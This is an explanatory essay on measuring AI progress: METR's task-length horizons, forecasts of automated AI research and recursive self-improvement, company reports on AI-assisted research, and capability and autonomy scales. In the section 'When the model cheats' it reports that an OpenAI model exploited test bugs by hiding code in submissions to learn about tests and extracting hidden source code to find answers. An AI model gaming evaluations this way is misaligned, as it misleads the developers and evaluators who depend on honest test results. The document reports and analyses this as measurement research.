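The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it to be how long an agent can work unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. For METR, a typical long task is repairing a complicated system in which each fix exposes a new problem.

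A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only with the tasks where its results were mixed.

### From minutes to hours

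The table shows how the 50% horizon grew over three years. The first five rows come from METR (2026), which retested older models on an enlarged suite in January. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. All intervals are METR's 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
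| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Tested in March 2026 | "At least 16 hours" | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

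The measured rate of growth depends on the starting year. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR again estimated the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period, but at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by between three and four in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17.

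The faster rates are based on fewer models and depend partly on the choice of tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which made the trend steeper.

METR also corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting on 3 March 2026. A penalty on steep curves had made all the curves slightly too flat. Strong models pass most of the short tasks, and a curve that falls too gently from there reaches 50% at too long a task length. According to METR, the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The mistake had generally made 80% horizons too short. The table's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the five figures above it are older.

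### The ceiling of the test

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and by 2026 it was running out of them. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, and only 31 take eight hours or more. People had been timed completing only five of those 31, so the lengths of the rest were estimates. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The model's horizon, given as "at least 16 hours", could therefore be much longer.

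Near the ceiling, a few tasks can change the result a lot. About 15% of the tasks are public. Without them, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removes a handful of machine-learning problems on which it scored highly. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised these problems. *how to game the metr plot* points out a similar weakness lower on the scale. In 2025, when the best models' horizons were between one and four hours, the suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Their topics were public, so a company could raise its score by improving its model on those topics, even without meaning to.

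Because of how the curve is fitted, a model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Without the stray failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

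These problems affect the growth rate less than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For example, an error that doubled every human time would double every horizon without changing the growth rate. The growth rate could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

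The time a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that human time tracks difficulty for AI well over the whole task suite, but with a notable kink for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Doublings at different points on the scale may therefore represent different amounts of progress.

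### When the model cheats

The ceiling became harder to interpret in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counted it as cheating when a model exploited a bug in the test or used a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose information about the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

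METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

Changing the scoring rule can change the horizon by a factor of about 24. Even at METR's fastest growth rate, a doubling every 89 days, the horizon would take more than a year to grow that much.

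None of the rules is obviously right. Someone who wants to hand work to the model should probably prefer the strict one, since an agent that passes the shop's tests by tampering with them has not stopped the double charges. But the strict rule may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task without one. Throwing out the attempts avoids having to judge whether it could, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three values robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

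### What a 50% horizon leaves out

An agent fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that this is a low bar and that nobody has data for success rates of 95% or 99%. He is right about the data, but METR's formula gives an idea of how much shorter tasks might have to be for an agent to reach those rates.

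On the original suite, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. At 80%, the term (1/p − 1) is one quarter, so:

`27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/b)`

This makes 1/b about 1.71. At 95% the term in brackets is 1/19, so the horizon is 289 × (1/19)^1.71, or about two minutes. At 99% the term is 1/99, and the horizon is about seven seconds.

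The two-minute and seven-second figures are extrapolations. METR says it can't fit a 99% horizon with a suite of this kind. It would need around 300 very different tasks in each length range, more than it has in total, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If mistakes in the test made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could reach a 99% success rate at any length.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Success then declines like radioactivity, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

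`success rate = 0.5^(t / h)`

With a half-life of 289 minutes, the agent would succeed 80% of the time at 93 minutes. The two models give very different results for Claude Opus 4.5:

| Success rate | METR's fitted curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 95% | About 2 minutes (extrapolated) | About 21 minutes |
| 99% | About 7 seconds (extrapolated) | About 4 minutes |

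The gap at 80% is probably too large to be explained by METR's choice of curve. METR found that other reasonable curves could as much as double recent models' 80% horizons, but that would raise 27 minutes only to 54. A likelier explanation is that tasks differ in more than length. If a model can't do a certain kind of task at all, it will fail at the ten-minute version as well as the ten-hour one. Ord's model doesn't account for such failures, so it may overestimate success on short tasks. METR's curve may underestimate it, because a few odd failures on easy tasks flatten the curve.

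METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% horizon, since the 80% horizon has done so. The 80% horizon would have to double about three and a half times from Claude Opus 4.5's level to reach 289 minutes. If it doubles every 131 days, the leading models would reach 289 minutes at 80% roughly 15 months after reaching it at 50%.

The success rate a user needs depends on how hard it is to find mistakes. If the shop has good tests, the owner can let an agent with a 50% success rate attempt a repair and throw away the failures. If the agent is issuing refunds and nobody checks them, even a 95% success rate leaves one refund in 20 wrong. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

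### Why clear tests help

Clear tests help both when an agent is working and when developers train its model. During a task, a failed test shows the agent that something is wrong, and often where, which helps it correct the mistake. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training adjusts its weights to make the successful ones more likely. A computer can check millions of times whether a program runs or a sum is correct, but it is much harder to check whether a company chose the right product to develop, and the answer may not be known for years.

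The port of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, shows what agents can do under good conditions. Porting a program means rewriting it for another language or system so that it still does the same job. With one engineer supervising, agents ported 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. An engineer would need months just to read that much code carefully.

Few jobs suit agents as well as this port did. The old program already defined what the new one should do, so nobody had to decide which features users wanted, and any difference in behavior gave the agents a specific fault to look for. The agents could also work on separate parts at the same time, so despite its size, the port is a poor example of a long task in METR's sense. Its line count doesn't measure the quality of the code, and the tests can't catch faults in anything they don't cover.

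Most office work is messier than METR's tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program scores every METR task, none involves working with other agents, few require the careful use of a scarce resource, and mistakes rarely have severe consequences. An agent repairing a shop's live payment system could lose the shop money with one bad command. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. That goes too far, because a rise from minutes to hours on the same kind of task is real progress, and some paid programming resembles these tasks. But he is right that the horizon can't simply be applied to other work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole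 instead of by automatic tests.

METR has since tried to measure some of that messier work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is its next update, published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks but were weaker on work that required judgement. For example, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, although the best recent models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

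Companies have also begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of its researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from such data that the 80% horizon for real tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He says projections based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times too high.

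Those ratios probably exaggerate the fault in METR's measurements. Naam compares the companies' results with horizons projected from a general index of AI ability, not with METR's measured horizons. The last measured value he gives is an 80% horizon of four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is still 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, though OpenAI was using newer models in October.

Part of the remaining gap comes from how the two sides measure time. METR times people who are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, while a company's researchers already know their own code. Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. A job that takes the freelancer four hours might then take the researcher 24 minutes, so an agent that completes it would get credit for four hours on METR's scale but only 24 minutes on the company's.

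## Automating AI research

Many of the tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand to agents are steps in building the next AI model. Unlike repairing an online shop, finding a cheaper way to train language models can lead to a better agent, which may find the next improvement sooner. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this loop, so many forecasters treat automated AI research as the step that could lead quickly from general AI to superintelligence.

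In the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, the loop leads from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year, as co-author Eli Lifland explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. A system could start the loop without being good at everything. It might be able to run an AI laboratory but not calm an angry customer, and still help build a successor that could do both.

### Five milestones

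The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group behind *AI 2027*, sets out five milestones on the way to superintelligence. An "AGI project" here means a company's effort to build AGI.

| Milestone | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Replace an AGI project's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Do all the project's AI research and development, making its human researchers obsolete |
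| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Exceed the project's best researcher by twice the gap between the best researcher and the median one |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Equal or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

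The project defines each milestone by a thought experiment. For the automated coder, a leading AI company sends home all its human coders and leaves the work to AI. The system qualifies if it uses no more than 5% of the company's computing power and the work goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. A superhuman AI researcher must qualify as an automated coder. It must also, using 1% of the computing power, choose and interpret experiments as well as a staff whose members all equal the company's best researcher, so despite its name it only has to match the best human.

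The project defines the superintelligent AI researcher using standard deviations, which measure how widely abilities vary within a group. The AI's lead over the best researcher must be twice that researcher's lead over the median. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, the AI must be nine above it. A TED-AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if it had a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

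AC, SAR and SIAR describe ability in AI research, while TED-AI and ASI cover almost all cognitive work. An AI could become an excellent AI researcher without becoming an equally good lawyer, and the project acknowledges that its model converts one kind of ability into the other only very roughly.

### From one milestone to the next

To predict when an automated coder will arrive, the model extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizons to the length at which the forecasters think AI could replace a coding staff. Nobody knows what that length is. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, wonders whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. In the model, the trend could also slow if chips, investment or staff grow more slowly, or speed up with help from AI. The forecasters also expect each doubling to be easier than the last, because a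 system that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

After coding, the model covers what the project calls research taste, the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. Suppose a company has enough chips to run ten large experiments a month. Even if automated coders prepare a thousand, the company can still run only ten, so it gains more from choosing them well than from preparing more. The time from AC to SAR depends on how good the AIs' taste is when they take over coding, how quickly it improves, and how much a company short of chips benefits from faster coding.

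Once AI does all the research, its taste keeps improving, so it learns more from each experiment, but good ideas become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of AI's boost to research takes less time than the one before, even without more chips or better coding. The project calls this a "taste-only singularity". It happens in 38% of the model's simulations, but not in the median case, where each doubling would take about 20% longer than the last.

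The full model also includes growth in computing power, which can keep progress going when better taste alone is not enough. In some simulations, AI goes from SAR to ASI within months. In others, the loop stalls until the company gets more chips. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that AI will get from automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43% chance that it will do so in less than three. In his own forecast, he raises these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out how AI could help design and make chips. The percentages are less exact than they look, since the project describes many of the model's settings as "intuitive guesses".

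### The part that stays slow

How much a laboratory gains from fast coding depends on the rest of its work. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the overall gain:

`speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)`

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days of that work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to eight and the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days, about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, which is five times as fast.

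The part that AI cannot speed up grows from 20% of the old project to 71% of the new one. Anthropic has run into this problem with its Claude AI models. Human code review has become the bottleneck at the company as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Claude can write 80% of the code without speeding up 80% of the research, because researchers also study results, discuss plans and wait for experiments. If writing code took 40% of their time and Claude made it ten times faster, their research would go only about 1.6 times as fast. A coding agent, however fast, can't double the overall pace unless it speeds up tasks that took at least half of the researchers' time.

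The formula assumes that the tasks follow one another, that AI does them as well as people did, and that the laboratory keeps doing the same kind of research. A laboratory might switch to projects that need a lot of code but few experiments, which would raise p. More code could also lengthen the queue for the same chips, stretching the other 20 days to 30.

### When improvement feeds itself

Amdahl's law gives the gain from a particular set of tools. Forecasters use a number called r to work out whether research would keep accelerating as it produced better tools. It is the number of times AI efficiency, the amount of AI work a fixed set of chips can do, doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the research done so far. A field with 1,000 researcher-years behind it needs another 1,000 to double its cumulative effort, and 2,000 more to double it again.

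Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. To double efficiency once, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one. But the chips now do twice as much research per month. Dividing the growth in work by the growth in speed gives the length of each doubling relative to the one before, which the AI Futures Project calls b:

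`b = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)`

If r is 1, both the work and the speed double, so every doubling takes the same time. If r is 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much work, and at twice the speed it takes 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.5, the next doubling needs four times as much work and takes twice as long. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
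|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14.3 months | 17 months | 20.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

If r is below 1, AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly. If r is 2, the doubling times never add up to more than 41 months, so in theory efficiency would become infinite within that time. In practice, physical limits or a falling r would stop this growth first.

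The *AI 2027* forecast used values of r of 2.77 and 1.56 at different points, which make each doubling take between 64% and 78% as long as the last. The newer model doesn't rely on a single r, but the 20% lengthening in its median case corresponds to an r of about 0.8. Within a year, the same group went from forecasting that doublings would get shorter to forecasting, in its median case, that they would get longer, mostly because it lowered its estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves.

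The calculation assumes fixed hardware, so any acceleration has to come from better software. It also assumes that AI does all the research, that doubling efficiency doubles the research done, and that r stays constant. If laboratories keep adding chips, AI can improve at a steady pace even with r below 1. But the acceleration can stall even with r above 1 if experiments need more chips than the laboratory has.

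### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is far short of a superhuman AI researcher. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

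OpenAI published records of how its research staff use coding agents. In mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The figure measures running time, so six hours spent on a bad idea count as much as six hours spent solving the problem.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed their tasks between January and July, and grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. Success rates generally rose in several groups, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An agent that needs correcting can still save a researcher hours, but she can't leave it unsupervised. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If many of those were failures, the published success rates are too high.

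OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Every type grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the output. The number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so the agents may not account for all of that increase.

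Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, measures how work is divided between people and AI. It uses another Epoch AI scheme, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

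Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. A model could easily give Claude too much credit, for example if an engineer redid part of a task without mentioning it on Slack. Like OpenAI's figures, the index is self-reported. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor key metrics.

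Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* calls the result the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index doesn't measure speed. Even if the work that Claude leads took no time at all, Amdahl's law implies that research and development overall would be only 1.35 times as fast. The tasks on which Claude only collaborates would add to this speed-up, but the index doesn't show by how much.

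Anthropic has published two very different estimates of how much AI speeds up its work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, for which surveyed engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. In August, the company said its research was significantly faster with AI but that it did not yet believe it was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Both could be right. If Claude made people four times as fast at 60% of their work and no faster at the rest, they would be about 1.8 times as fast overall.

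The lower figure is probably safer, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. A 2025 METR study found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive, although they believed the tools had helped. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but survey respondents can still misjudge their effect. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it.

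### Tests of original research

Agents have become good at reproducing published research. In the CORE-Bench test, an AI system is given the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum score fifteen months later. The agents don't have to decide what is worth studying, because the original researchers already did.

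The evidence on original research is more mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?*, in which AI-generated ideas were rated highly compared with people's. They also cite Trehan and Chopra's *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), which found weaknesses in both taste and execution across four attempts at autonomous research. Four attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, and a highly rated idea may still not work.

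Anthropic reports better results for Claude's judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This comparison is also self-reported, and an agent that often makes good decisions may still not produce a good paper, because a paper requires many decisions in a row.

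METR tried to estimate the monetary value of AI agents' research. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would yield a gain of about 4%. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each on improving the March 2026 version, which was already highly optimised, and they made only small contributions.

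*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Critics say AI research agents find only the easy improvements, the low-hanging fruit. If so, once those are gone, a laboratory will gain little from running more copies of the same agent and will have to wait for a model that can find harder ones.

### Is AI already improving itself?

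In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. He called for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Earlier that month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned that faster AI progress was creating new dangers and called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown by AI companies, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

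Pachocki's essay came out on the same day as OpenAI's figures on its research agents, and Willison (2026) joked that recursive self-improvement (RSI) was OpenAI's "new AGI". Like AGI, the term has many meanings. According to METR (2026), some people use it for any case in which AI's abilities help to improve AI, while others require growth faster than exponential, or research that AI carries out without people. Amodei's claim is right in the first sense, since Claude helps to build its successors, but it would be wrong in the last, because Anthropic has found no part of its research that Claude does without people. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself on a path where AI makes research more efficient but people still choose the direction of that research.

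Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term RSI. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training chips. Even full automation might not be enough, because good ideas may become harder to find. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

`return to research × research gain per point × points per gain in efficiency > 1`

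The return to research has the same role as r. The paper estimates it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The points are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. Increasing efficiency by a factor of about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points, so each extra point has to raise research effort by about 15% for the product to exceed 1 (1 × 0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1).

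Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, productivity rose about 9% per point. The product is then about 0.6, and the authors conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration. At 15% per point, research would have become more than nine times as productive.

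This estimate depends on Anthropic's staff survey, so even the main outside analysis relies partly on self-reported data. According to that analysis, the fourfold gain is very likely too high. If Anthropic's research had sped up less than twofold over the same 16 points, the gain would be below 4.5% per point.

Other plausible assumptions would reverse the conclusion. The authors expect newer models to add more per point than older ones did. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the gain would have been 19% per point, above the threshold. The return to research could also be higher. One estimate they cite puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would be enough. Two of the authors call the calculation very loose in their METR note and say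 they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become much better at speeding up training code, which a computer can test, without improving as quickly at work that is hard to check. Some improvements are also limited in size. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its possible efficiency, better code can at most double its speed. Progress could speed up briefly, then slow when the remaining problems are ones AI can't help with.

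In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Naam doubts that an explosion has begun and reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, though OpenAI says that success rates have generally risen. Success rates are a poor guide to the agents' progress because researchers choose which tasks to give them. If researchers give better agents harder four-hour tasks, the success rate can stay flat while the agents improve. It can also rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learn which tasks to avoid.

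Even a clear speed-up in AI progress would not prove that AI was causing it, because laboratories are also buying more chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a model similar to that of Cunningham and colleagues to show that AI can progress rapidly without a self-amplifying loop. It also shows that such a loop can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate.

The slowdown that Amodei and Pachocki want could be hard to achieve by restricting one model at a time. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then its newest model, because it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed, but its researchers moved chips to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

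## Scales for naming the stages

Anyone who wants to slow down work on the most advanced AI needs a way to identify those systems. AGI is a poor dividing line because people can't agree on when a system crosses it. In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time" and expected people to disagree even about the year it arrived.

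Researchers and companies have proposed scales with several steps instead. Some rank systems by how well they perform, and others by how much they do without supervision. Several recent proposals replace the ranking with a separate record of each ability.

### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

In November 2023, Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, published one of the most cited scales. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks it can do at that level. The examples in the table come from the paper and date from September 2023.

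| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online services that pass small jobs to people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | None yet |
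| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Imagen | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | The protein-structure program AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

To be Competent at writing English, a system has to write at least as well as half of the adults who are literate and fluent in it. A general system qualifies for a level only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. Physical tasks don't count, but learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help do.

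Morris and colleagues classify Siri and Alexa as Competent Narrow AI, but don't explain which skilled adults they are comparing them with, and few people train for tasks like setting timers. The classification is reasonable for the short commands that the old assistants handled well, but it looks generous for general knowledge, since Siri on Apple's HomePod answered only about half of the questions correctly in the 2018 Loup Ventures test.

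The level numbers can also be misleading. Alexa is at Level 2 and the ChatGPT of 2023 only at Level 1, though ChatGPT could do far more. This is because Alexa was rated on a short list of tasks and ChatGPT on most cognitive work. O'Neill and colleagues class Siri, Alexa and ChatGPT as narrow, so they disagree with Google DeepMind only about ChatGPT.

Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They called this combination "Emerging AGI". They thought the next level, Competent AGI, best matched what most people had meant by AGI, and that reaching it might bring rapid social change.

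Their top level is easier to reach than superintelligence under some other definitions. A system qualifies if it outperforms everyone at a wide range of tasks, even by a small margin. The AI Futures Project's definition requires a much larger lead.

Morris and colleagues grade what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A system that could do a bookkeeper's work would keep its level even if the law required a human signature. They admit that a system can perform worse in use than it could in principle. They rate DALL-E 2, a 2022 image generator, as Expert because it drew better than most people can. But they suspect that many users got only Competent results because they didn't know how to word their requests.

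Morris and colleagues also didn't specify a test for the scale, leaving open which tasks to use and how many a system must pass. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too. Elsewhere they ask only for "most" tasks, which could mean 51% or 95%. The required share could determine the level of a system that is excellent at programming but poor at operating a spreadsheet.

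### How much the AI does alone

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale, which describes how a person and an AI system divide the work.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Drawing in a paint program |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and AI does small parts of it | Reading a sign with a translation app |
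| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Summarising a set of documents |
| 3: Collaborator | The person and the AI share the work as equals | Training with a chess program |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and the person guides it or does parts of the task | Using AI to advance scientific discovery |
| 5: Agent | AI works entirely alone | An autonomous personal assistant, not yet possible in 2023 |

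More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy possible, but users can still choose lower ones. The owner of the online shop that charges customers twice could ask an agent only to suggest a cause, or let it repair the payment system overnight. Morris and colleagues expect people to sometimes choose less autonomy for safety, for education or because they enjoy doing the task themselves.

They also predicted that AI would probably lead the work only once it reached Expert AGI, and work entirely alone only at Virtuoso AGI or above. Agents have since led large software projects without being nearly that good at everything else. When agents ported Bun's half a million lines of code under one engineer's supervision, they were arguably working at autonomy Level 4, but few people would claim that they outperformed 90% of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues had noted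 that a general system's uneven abilities might permit more autonomy on the tasks it does best.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sets out five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. "Consultant" can be confusing because here it refers to the person, not the AI. In the shop, an operator would direct the agent's work, an approver would step in only before a risky action, such as changing the live payment system, and an observer would just watch. The model and its tools could be identical in all three cases. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capability.

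Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define autonomy differently, as the capacity to act without outside direction. An agent that could finish a repair alone but must wait for the owner's approval has a lot of autonomy by their definition but little in the design sense. Anyone comparing autonomy ratings needs to know whether each rating describes what the agent could do or what its developer lets it do.

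### A profile for agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents on autonomy and three other properties: efficacy (how much an agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity (how complicated a goal it can pursue) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can handle). They combine the grades into an "agentic profile" instead of a single level.

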